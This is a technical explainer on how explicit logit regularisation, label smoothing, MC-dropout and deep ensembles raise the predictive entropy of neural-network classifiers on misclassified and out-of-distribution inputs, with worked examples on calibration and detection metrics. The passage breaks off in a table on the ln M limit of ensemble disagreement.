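# Explicit regularisation, MC-dropout and deep ensembles as sources of neural-network uncertainty on misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs

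## What does it mean for a classifier to say "I don't know"?

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each of K fixed classes, with the probabilities summing to 1. It predicts the class with the highest probability. A network with ten classes has no eleventh output for "none of these" or "too close to call", so any uncertainty has to appear in how the probability is spread across the ten. Research on predictive uncertainty examines whether it does, especially on inputs that the network misclassifies and inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a human.

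Three methods aim to produce more of that doubt. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises confident outputs or large raw scores. Dropout normally switches off random units only during training, but MC-dropout also does this at test time and averages the predictions from many random masks. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, compared all three with a vanilla network, a single network trained without any of them. They used high predictive entropy as the measure of the "I don't know" they wanted on misclassified and unfamiliar inputs.

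### From logits to entropy

The last layer of the network produces K unnormalised scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding the same constant to all three logits does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which keeps the classes in the same order but makes the prediction much less confident.

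Confidence is the largest of the probabilities. It cannot fall below 1/K. Predictive entropy uses the whole distribution:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when every class has the same share. That maximum is 2.30 nats for 10 classes and 4.61 for 100, so an entropy of 2 means near-total doubt on a ten-class problem and a fairly narrow shortlist on a hundred-class one. Some distributions over ten classes give a feel for the scale:

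| Probabilities over ten classes | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 on every class | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The two middle rows have the same confidence but very different entropies. Only entropy distinguishes a prediction split between two classes from one that weakly favours a single class over many others.

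Entropy reaches ln K only if all K logits are equal, which rarely happens by accident. Softmax outputs are seldom close to uniform, even for an input that belongs to no class. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential, because a small addition to one logit shifts a lot of probability.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel studied two detection problems together. Error detection is predicting whether the network has misclassified a test input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is predicting whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

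Maximum entropy is a reasonable target for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs but a questionable one for misclassified inputs. A misclassified input belongs to one of the classes the network was trained on, but the network chose another. Suppose a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, receives a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. It should put about half the probability on each, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. A uniform output over all ten classes would have the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats, but it would discard the evidence that the picture doesn't show a truck. In most tests, an OOD input comes from a class that the network never saw in training. A standard example for this network is a photographed house-number digit from the SVHN dataset. None of the ten classes is correct for the digit, so a uniform output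 is appropriate.

Many unfamiliar inputs fall between these cases. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, studied inputs from outside the training distribution that still have a correct label, such as a dog of a breed missing from the training set. Their gender classifier, trained on faces aged 18 to 59, was 12 times more likely to make a wrong prediction with 99% confidence when the face came from another age group. A classifier should be less confident about such faces, but not completely uncertain, because they still have a correct label that it may be able to predict.

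In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that detectors built on a classifier's uncertainty conflate being uncertain with being OOD. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. For example, the cat-or-dog photograph is uncertain but not OOD, while a network may properly be certain about the unseen breed even though it is OOD.

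### Calibration, likelihood and temperature

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If one bin has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them (85%) are right, its gap is 0.10. If the only other bin has 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.60 and 22 of them (55%) are right, its gap is 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

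Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bin edges fall. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists this bias among the reasons for caution. A classifier can also have an ECE of zero without helping anyone decide which answers to doubt, for example if it is right 75% of the time and gives every input a confidence of 0.75.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p for the correct class. A probability of 0.9 on the right answer gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and there is no upper limit. NLL is also the standard training loss, where it is called cross-entropy. In expectation it is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so it is odd that networks trained on it are miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still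 lower the training loss by becoming more confident about them. In part of their training run on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, the network overfit to NLL, and its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its predicted probabilities got worse.

The easiest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits of a trained network by one number T, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted class never changes. Going from logits of 4, 2, 0 to 2, 1, 0, as above, is temperature scaling with T = 2, and it raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature raises entropy in general. They also point out that if the held-out set contains no errors, the fit drives T towards zero and makes the network more confident than before.

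For a vanilla ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image network) on CIFAR-100, Joo and Chung report an ECE of 13.95% and an NLL of 1.31. Temperature scaling reduced these to 8.41% and 1.15, but a sizeable gap between confidence and accuracy remained.

### The level of a score and the ranking it gives

To catch bad inputs, we need an uncertainty score that is higher for them than for good inputs. The standard measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three correctly classified inputs have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two misclassified ones have entropies of 0.4 and 1.9. The misclassified input has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

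Selective classification uses the same ordering to decide which inputs to answer. The system answers when uncertainty is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, risk is the error rate among those answers, and a risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold varies. With the five inputs above, risk is 40% at full coverage. Dropping the most uncertain input leaves one error in four answers, a risk of 25%. At 60% coverage, risk rises to 33% because the next input dropped was classified correctly, and at 40% coverage it is zero. A perfect ordering would already reach zero risk at 60% coverage.

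*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) plots error rate against the share of images answered for a vision transformer on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. The network mislabels 19.3% of all images. When it answers only the 80% it is most confident about, the error rate on those images drops to 9.8%. To keep the error rate at 5%, it has to abstain on more than a third of the images.

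AUROC and the risk-coverage curve depend only on the order of the scores. If every entropy in the five-input example doubled, or rose by one nat, both would stay the same. ECE and NLL depend on the values themselves, such as whether predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. A score can rank inputs well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability as their score, which became the historical baseline for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. It ranked inputs well in their experiments, though its values were misleading as probabilities. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% on its mistakes, but the AUROC for detecting those mistakes was 93%. A network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but the score still separated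 noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

*Know When You're Wrong* shows the same split in language models, where confidence comes from the probabilities of the answer. In that 2026 paper, Qwen3 4B has a much worse ECE on the trivia questions of TriviaQA (0.255) than on the school mathematics of GSM8K (0.069), but a better AUROC for catching its errors (0.829 against 0.773). The degenerate case is a score that barely moves. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering 2,000 questions about images, had an average confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 55.6%. A threshold on such a score lets everything through. (Part of this may be an artefact of how the experimenters combined token probabilities over very short answers, as they acknowledge.)

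A score that always stays near maximum entropy would be just as useless. Temperature scaling can easily produce one, because increasing T pushes the output for every input towards the uniform distribution. The average entropy on errors can therefore approach ln K without showing which inputs are errors. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows formally that monotonic recalibration, which keeps scores in the same order, cannot bring a selective classifier any closer to the perfect ordering.

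With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has probability 0.5 on each of two classes and almost none elsewhere, while another has 0.55 on one class and 0.05 on each of the other nine. The second starts with the higher confidence, but at T = 2 its confidence falls to 0.27 while the first stays at about 0.5. In practice the effect can be small. In the ImageNet test of Lafage and colleagues, temperature scaling moved the risk at 80% coverage from 9.81% to 9.79% and the AUROC on clearly different OOD images from 90.75% to 90.44%. This is a weak test, however, because the network's NLL didn't change either, which suggests that there was little to correct.

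NBAUCC, the detection measure that Joo and Chung chose, uses fixed confidence thresholds and therefore responds to level as well as ranking.

### How overconfident are ordinary networks?

High confidence on errors does not by itself show that a classifier is faulty. A classifier that gives 0.95 confidence to every input and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its average confidence on its mistakes is also 0.95. Comparing confidence with accuracy over all inputs gives better evidence, and Guo and colleagues found a clear change between generations of networks on this measure. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a small 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations inside the network) and weaker weight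 decay were all associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these were the causes.

Such networks usually express very little uncertainty. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 for one on CIFAR-100. Even if the remaining 0.006 were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, the entropy would be about 0.06 nats, out of a maximum of 4.61.

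Networks do not reliably become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy gave highly confident labels to SVHN digits, which belong to none of their classes, in some training runs and not in others, although the runs differed only in random seed. Across five seeds, the AUROC for detecting these digits by entropy had a standard deviation of 3.43 points, against 1.33 for the alternative loss being tested.

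This does not hold for every current architecture. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that older image networks go from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the test images differ more from the training data, whereas ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, remains underconfident even under severe shift. A method that adds entropy everywhere would improve the older networks' calibration but worsen ConvNeXt's.

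## How does a training penalty raise predictive entropy?

The gradient of cross-entropy shows why ordinary training keeps making a network more confident. With respect to the logit of class k it is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Softmax always leaves the correct class a little below 1, so gradient descent keeps raising its logit and lowering the rest. Explicit regularisation sets a second force against this one, on every training input:

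loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength. At some finite point the pull of the penalty cancels that of cross-entropy.

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyse logit penalties in linear classifiers with two classes. If a linear boundary can separate the training data, training without a penalty drives the logits towards infinity. A convex penalty on the logits gives each input's loss a minimum at a finite logit, and training gathers the logits around that value. For instance, with a weight of 0.9 on cross-entropy and 0.1 on the squared logit, the minimum is at a logit of about 1.1, or a probability of 0.75 for the correct class. In their simulation, the logits of test inputs also gathered around the minimum, but less tightly.

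Beck and colleagues also find that the strength of the penalty mainly affects the length of the weight vector and hardly affects its direction. Accuracy depends only on the direction, so a penalty can lower confidence a lot with little loss of accuracy. Their proof requires Gaussian data or a quadratic loss, so the result is suggestive for deep networks but not guaranteed to hold.

### The confidence penalty

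The most direct way to raise entropy is to reward it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple β of the entropy from the loss:

loss = −ln p_y − βH(p)

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class. The gradient with respect to logit k is

pₖ − yₖ + βpₖ(ln pₖ + H)

The quantity −ln pₖ measures how surprising class k would be, and H is the average surprise. The penalty therefore lowers the logits of classes that are less surprising than average, especially the predicted class, and raises the logits of those that are more surprising.

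The logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example give an entropy of 0.44 nats. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy gradients are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, so training without the penalty would raise the top logit further. With β = 1, the penalty adds 0.258, −0.200 and −0.059 to these gradients. The total gradient for the top logit is then positive, so training lowers that logit even though the prediction is correct. With β = 0.1, the total is −0.107, and the logit still rises, but more slowly.

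Pereyra and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty that applies only while entropy is below a threshold. It was meant to have no effect early in training, when outputs are still uncertain, and to act near the end, when overfitting sets in. Training seemed to converge faster with this version, but the threshold is a second setting to tune, and the plain penalty did about as well in most of their experiments.

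### Label smoothing and the opposite divergence

Label smoothing changes the target instead of the loss function. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, define it, the network trains on

sₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K

which takes a fraction α of the probability from the correct class and shares it equally among all K. The gradient is pₖ − sₖ, which reaches zero when the prediction equals the smoothed target. With α = 0.1 and 100 classes, the correct class has a target of 0.901 and each of the other 99 has 0.001. The entropy of that target is

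−0.901 ln 0.901 − 99 × 0.001 ln 0.001 = 0.094 + 0.684 = 0.78 nats

The maximum is 4.61. A network that fits its smoothed labels perfectly is thus still fairly sure of every training input. (Some implementations share α among the wrong classes only, as *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) does, which makes the top target exactly 0.9.)

Both methods pull the prediction p towards the uniform distribution u, but they measure the distance differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution q to another r is Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/rₖ). It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping them changes its value. For the confidence penalty the relevant divergence is

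KL(p‖u) = ln K − H(p)

so subtracting βH is the same as adding βKL(p‖u), apart from a constant. The label-smoothing loss, as Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, decompose it, contains the reverse:

KL(u‖p) = −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln pₖ

Relative to a cross-entropy term with weight 1, this divergence has a weight of α/(1 − α), as *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives it, or 0.11 for α = 0.1. (The formula that Pereyra and colleagues print has a minus sign in front of the divergence. That would reward confidence, and the equivalence holds only with a plus.)

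The difference shows when a network becomes very confident:

| Logits | KL(p‖u), confidence penalty | KL(u‖p), label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.66 | 1.04 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 1.01 | 2.92 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 1.10 | 18.90 |

The confidence penalty levels off at ln K, which is 1.10 for three classes. Once nearly all the probability is on one class, entropy is close to zero and further growth of the logits barely increases the penalty. Label smoothing continues to penalise this growth, because KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any class approaches zero probability. Zhou and colleagues show that smoothing adds exactly α times the gap between the correct class's logit and the average logit to the loss. This term penalises the correct class's logit even when the network predicts another class, and a later section discusses the consequences for errors.

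For both label smoothing and the confidence penalty, we can work out where training would settle if the network could fit every input freely. With label smoothing, the predicted distribution would match the smoothed target. With the confidence penalty, setting the gradient to zero gives p_y × g = 1/β, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class, β is the weight of the penalty, and g is the logit of the correct class minus the logit shared by all the other classes.

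| Penalty | 10 classes: confidence, entropy | 100 classes: confidence, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.910, 0.50 nats | 0.901, 0.78 nats |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996, 0.004 nats | 0.996, 0.05 nats |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.476, 1.84 nats | 0.276, 3.92 nats |
| Maximum entropy | 0.100, 2.30 nats | 0.010, 4.61 nats |

Depending on its weight β, the same confidence penalty can have almost no effect or push even correctly classified training inputs close to maximum entropy. Pereyra and colleagues settled on β = 0.1 for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for MNIST and 2.5 for machine translation, while a label smoothing of 0.1 worked best on almost every task. They tuned for task performance rather than uncertainty, and on CIFAR-10 a penalty with β = 0.1 encourages hardly any entropy.

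Wang describes two related losses. Focal loss multiplies −ln p_y by (1 − p_y)^γ, which reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies correctly with confidence. It has a lower bound that contains −γH(p), so it indirectly rewards entropy. Unlike label smoothing, a margin penalty applies only to logit gaps larger than a chosen margin.

### Why penalise the size of the logits?

Joo and Chung chose to penalise the logits themselves. They start from an inequality that links likelihood to calibration. Let c be the network's confidence on an input and a the probability that its prediction there is right. If the prediction is right, the correct class has probability c. If it is wrong, the correct class has at most what is left over, 1 − c. Averaged over test inputs, therefore:

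average of ln p_y ≤ average of [a ln c + (1 − a) ln(1 − c)]

If we group inputs with similar confidence, we can replace a with the group's accuracy. For a given accuracy, the right-hand side is then highest when confidence equals accuracy. For example, a group with an accuracy of 0.7 contributes −0.76 per input at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.61 at a confidence of 0.7. Joo and Chung call the negative of the right-hand side the expected calibration divergence. The right-hand side is never lower than the test log-likelihood, so a higher log-likelihood guarantees a better worst case for calibration.

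The guarantee is limited because the measure also improves when the network makes fewer mistakes. A perfectly calibrated group scores −0.61 at an accuracy of 0.7 and −0.20 at 0.95. The bound also limits only how bad calibration can be. In Joo and Chung's results for VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, the L1 penalty described below made the NLL worse, from 1.40 to 1.44, while the ECE fell from 16.9% to 11.4%. *h-calibration* (2025) finds no compelling theoretical link between penalties of this kind and calibration error, and lists several negative reports.

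The idea of penalising logit size came from temperature scaling, which improves the likelihood by changing only the size of the logits. A network trained to have smaller logits might not need temperature scaling. Joo and Chung measure size by the logit norm, which for one input is the length of the logit vector, √(Σzₖ²). For a set of inputs, they take the root mean square of these lengths.

The obvious tool is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and is already part of most training recipes. Joo and Chung suspected that the usual rate for a ResNet, 0.0001, was too low to matter, so they raised it. To get a target, they took the network trained at 0.0001 and found the logit norm it has after temperature scaling fitted on the test set. (That would be unfair as a method, but here it only serves as a yardstick.) None of the rates they tried came close to it:

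- At 0.001 and below, stronger decay improved likelihood and calibration, but the logits stayed far larger than the target.
- At 0.003 and above, decay overwhelmed the learning signal and all weights collapsed to zero, taking the logits with them. At 0.003 this happened around epoch 50 of training.

A rate between 0.001 and 0.003 may work, or a scheme that adapts the rate for each parameter, which Joo and Chung mention but do not try. Their later results suggest, though, that the size of the weights is the wrong thing to control. When they penalised the logits directly, the overall size of the weights often rose, and it never fell by more than 2%. A difference that Beck and colleagues point out may partly explain this. A penalty on logits acts on each input separately, while a penalty on weights acts on one quantity shared by all inputs and so gives no single input a target.

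Stopping training early did not work either, because the logits grow large early in training. On CIFAR-100, longer training gave slightly better NLL and ECE.

### Four penalties on the logits

Joo and Chung tested four penalties, none of which uses the labels. The first two are norms. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute logits, Σ|zₖ|, averaged over the inputs in a training batch. It pulls logits of any size towards zero with the same force. The squared L2 penalty is Σzₖ², also averaged over the batch. Its pull is proportional to the logit, so it acts mostly on large ones. Both penalties are positive even when ten logits all equal 5, although the output is then uniform.

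The sliced Wasserstein penalty treats the logit vectors of a batch as a cloud of points in K dimensions and measures how far the cloud is from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. It uses the Wasserstein distance of order one, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is hard to compute in many dimensions but easy in one, so the procedure projects every logit vector onto a random direction, sorts the resulting numbers and measures the area between their cumulative distribution and that of the Gaussian. It does this for 256 directions and averages the results.

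This penalty pulls the logits towards a standard Gaussian rather than towards zero. A standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions has a root-mean-square length of 10, and the logits of the two image networks trained with the penalty on CIFAR-100 had lengths of 9.67 and 9.72. On CIFAR-10, where the Gaussian's length is only 3.2, the logits of both networks had a length of 5.4 under a weaker penalty.

Projected error function regularisation (PER) is a simplification of the sliced Wasserstein penalty. Joo, Kang and Kim (2020), in *Regularizing Activations in Neural Networks via Distribution Matching with the Wasserstein Metric*, designed it for the activations in every layer, as a way to improve accuracy. Joo and Chung apply it to the logits alone. Sorting makes the inputs in a batch depend on one another, which is awkward when several machines share the batch. Joo and colleagues avoid the sorting with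 the Minkowski inequality, which bounds the distance for the whole batch by the average of the distances for single inputs. For one input with projected value h, that distance has a closed form:

h erf(h/√2) + √(2/π) exp(−h²/2)

The error function, erf, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The whole expression is the average distance between h and a random draw from a standard Gaussian. In training, PER needs only the gradient, and for each input the steps are:

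1. Draw a random direction θ, a vector of length 1 with one entry per class.
2. Project the logits onto it: h = θ·z.
3. Compute erf(h/√2), which is about 0.08 for h = 0.1, 0.68 for h = 1 and 0.997 for h = 3.
4. Multiply the result by θ, average over 256 directions, multiply by λ and add it to the cross-entropy gradient.

The pull is thus proportional to h when h is small, as with squared L2. When h is large, the pull is nearly constant, as with L1, so very large logits cannot dominate the training signal.

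The simplification also changes which logits minimise the penalty. The average distance to a Gaussian draw is smallest at h = 0, so PER pulls every input's logits towards zero, whereas the sliced Wasserstein penalty allows a spread. Averaged over all projection directions, the PER loss depends only on the length of the logit vector, since no direction is special. PER therefore in effect penalises that length, although Joo and colleagues present the random projections as a way to capture interactions between units. With 100 classes, a typical projection is a tenth of the length, about 4.4 for a vector of length 43.8 and 0.76 for one of length 7.56, so the pull weakens as the logits shrink.

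### How far do small logits limit confidence?

A short logit vector caps confidence, and we can compute the cap. Suppose the length is R and we want the most confident prediction possible. Subtracting the mean from all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged and never makes the vector longer, so the best logits sum to zero. Huang and colleagues prove that entropy is lowest when one logit is high and all the others are equal. Those two conditions and the length fix the values:

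top logit = R√((K − 1)/K), every other logit = −R/√(K(K − 1))

The gap between them is R√(K/(K − 1)), which for 100 classes is R√(100/99), or 1.005R. The confidence can then be no higher than

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−R√(K/(K − 1))))

The table applies this to the logit norms that Joo and Chung report for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Logit norm | Highest possible confidence | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
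|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 43.81 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| Squared L2 | 10.55 | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 9.67 | 0.994 | 0.06 |
| L1 | 9.07 | 0.989 | 0.11 |
| PER | 7.56 | 0.953 | 0.41 |

The vanilla network's logit norm allows a confidence of almost 1, and PER's allows about 0.95. These norms are root mean squares over many inputs, so an individual input can have a longer logit vector and a confidence above the cap in the table.

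Even if the caps hold, they are too loose to explain entropies near 4.61 nats. The norm would have to be under 4.6 to force confidence below 0.5, and under 2.4 to force it below 0.1. Entropy also depends on how the norm is distributed across the classes. A logit vector of norm 10 gives a confidence of 0.996 if only one entry is non-zero, but an entropy of about 4.1 nats if its 100 entries resemble independent Gaussian draws. Cross-entropy favours the first arrangement on training inputs, because the loss falls as confidence in the correct class rises, as far as the penalty allows.

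Huang and colleagues use the cap to explain a failure of label smoothing in language models, where the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models of three sizes to follow instructions. Smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the 3-billion and 1-billion models much less. Smaller models have narrower last layers, which limits the length of their logit vectors, and a large vocabulary raises the lowest entropy that a given length permits. On this account, the small models could not become very overconfident, so a penalty had little to correct.

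### Why might the effect reach errors and unfamiliar inputs?

All these penalties act on training inputs, and a modern network ends up classifying nearly all of those correctly. Yet Joo and Chung report high entropy on misclassified and OOD inputs. The following explanation is an interpretation that neither they nor anyone else cited here has proved.

The last layer adds up evidence from the features. On a typical training image, many features support the same class, so the top logit is much larger than the others. On a misleading or unfamiliar image, only some of those features respond, or they support different classes, so the gap is smaller. Suppose there are 100 classes and the gap shrinks to a fifth of its typical size. In a vanilla network, it might fall from 44 to 8.8, which still gives a confidence of 0.985 and an entropy of 0.14 nats. In a penalised network, it might fall from 7.6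 to 1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.04 and an entropy of 4.57 nats, almost the maximum. A penalty that leaves the network 95% confident on familiar inputs could therefore make its predictions close to uniform when the evidence is weak.

This depends on unfamiliar inputs producing weak evidence, which the loss does not enforce. An OOD image could strongly activate the features of one class, and training never applies the penalty to such an image. Joo and Chung show that logit norms on training inputs nearly match those on unseen inputs from the same distribution. This supports the idea that smaller logits carry over to test images, including misclassified ones. Their result does not cover OOD inputs, and it also means that correct predictions lose confidence along with wrong ones. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) make the same point about label smoothing and entropy penalties in *On Deep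 Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*. The penalty term is lowest at a confidence of 1/K for every input, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

Temperature scaling can shrink the logits in the same way without a penalty. Dividing the vanilla network's logits by 5.8 would reduce its gaps of 44 and 8.8 to the same 7.6 and 1.5. Joo and Chung's plots show that temperature scaling considerably raises a ResNet's entropy on OOD inputs. To do more than this, a penalty has to change which features the network learns, so that logit gaps shrink by a larger factor on misclassified and unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones.

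## How do MC-dropout and deep ensembles raise predictive entropy?

MC-dropout and deep ensembles average the probabilities from several predictions for the same input. When those predictions disagree, the average spreads over more classes and its entropy rises. A training penalty instead changes the output of a single network.

### The two procedures

Dropout switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at test time, when a network would normally use all its units with suitably rescaled weights. The "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, the general name for estimating an average from random draws. The steps are:

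1. Train one network with dropout.
2. For a test input, draw a random mask that decides which units to drop, run the network and keep the softmax probabilities.
3. Repeat with fresh masks until there are T probability vectors.
4. Average the T vectors and take the entropy of the average.

MC-dropout works with any network that already uses dropout, without retraining. Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. They then tested it on twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last, and the predicted class changed from 1 to 5 to 7. They plotted 100 passes for each image. For images near the middle of the series, the probability of the predicted class could vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between passes. Averaging passes that differ this much cannot produce a very confident prediction, even though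 a single pass might give 5 a very high probability.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, introduced the other procedure:

1. Give M networks of the same architecture different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently for each.
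3. Run the test input through all M networks.
4. Average the M probability vectors with equal weights and take the entropy of the average.

The original deep-ensemble method optionally includes adversarial training, which adds training inputs slightly altered to raise the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, a common way to make ensemble members differ, but this hurt performance. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

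MC-dropout and deep ensembles both average probabilities, and averaging logits would not have the same effect. Suppose one network gives two classes logits of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. The first network is almost certain of the first class, while the other gives the second class a probability of 0.88. Averaging their probabilities gives a confidence of 0.56 in the first class. Averaging their logits gives 5 and 1, which raises that confidence to 0.98, because the network with the larger logits has more influence on the average.

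### Member entropy and mutual information

The same mathematics covers both methods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, likewise treat the predictions of separate networks and of random passes through one network as the same kind of object, a finite set of probability vectors. Call each vector a member, write pₘₖ for the probability that member m gives class k, and write p̄ for the average of the M members. The entropy of the average is

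H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln p̄ₖ

Since ln p̄ₖ = ln pₘₖ − ln(pₘₖ/p̄ₖ), this splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

The first part of predictive entropy is the average entropy of the members. The second is the mutual information, which measures the members' disagreement by how far they are from their average. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard decomposition. By convention, member entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, from ambiguity in the data, and mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, from not knowing which network is right.

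If every member gives the blurred photograph a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it member entropy. If half the members are certain of cat and half are certain of dog, the average prediction is the same, but all 0.69 nats are mutual information. Predictive entropy is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases. A later section covers whether mutual information alone is a better score for OOD inputs.

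A KL divergence is never negative, so the entropy of the average is never below the average entropy of the members. The two are equal only if all members give the same probabilities. The average can have lower entropy than some of the members. For example, if one member gives two classes probabilities of 1 and 0 and another gives them 0.5 each, the average is 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.56 nats, less than the second member's 0.69. The inequality also does not apply to the prediction of a dropout network run in the usual way, with all units on, because that prediction is not one of the members. MC-dropout could therefore in principle give some inputs a lower entropy than the same network gives them with dropout off.

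On average, adding members never lowers entropy. The average prediction of M + 1 members is also the mean of the M + 1 averages formed by leaving out one member at a time, so by the same inequality its entropy is at least the mean of their entropies. This holds for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The penalties in the previous section act on member entropy, because a single network has no mutual information. MC-dropout and deep ensembles average the predictions of several members, which adds mutual information to the members' average entropy.

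### The ln M limit

Mutual information has a ceiling that depends on the number of members. The average probability p̄ₖ is a sum of M non-negative numbers divided by M, so it is at least pₘₖ/M for every member. The ratio pₘₖ/p̄ₖ is therefore at most M, which gives

KL(pₘ‖p̄) = Σₖ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ/p̄ₖ) ≤ Σₖ pₘₖ ln M = ln M

The mutual information is the average of the members' divergences, so if each divergence is at most ln M, the mutual information is too. It reaches ln M only when no two members assign any probability to the same class. It also cannot exceed ln K, the maximum entropy for K classes.

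| Members | Most that disagreement can add (nats) | Share of maximum entropy, 10 classes | Share of maximum entropy, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 30% | 15% |
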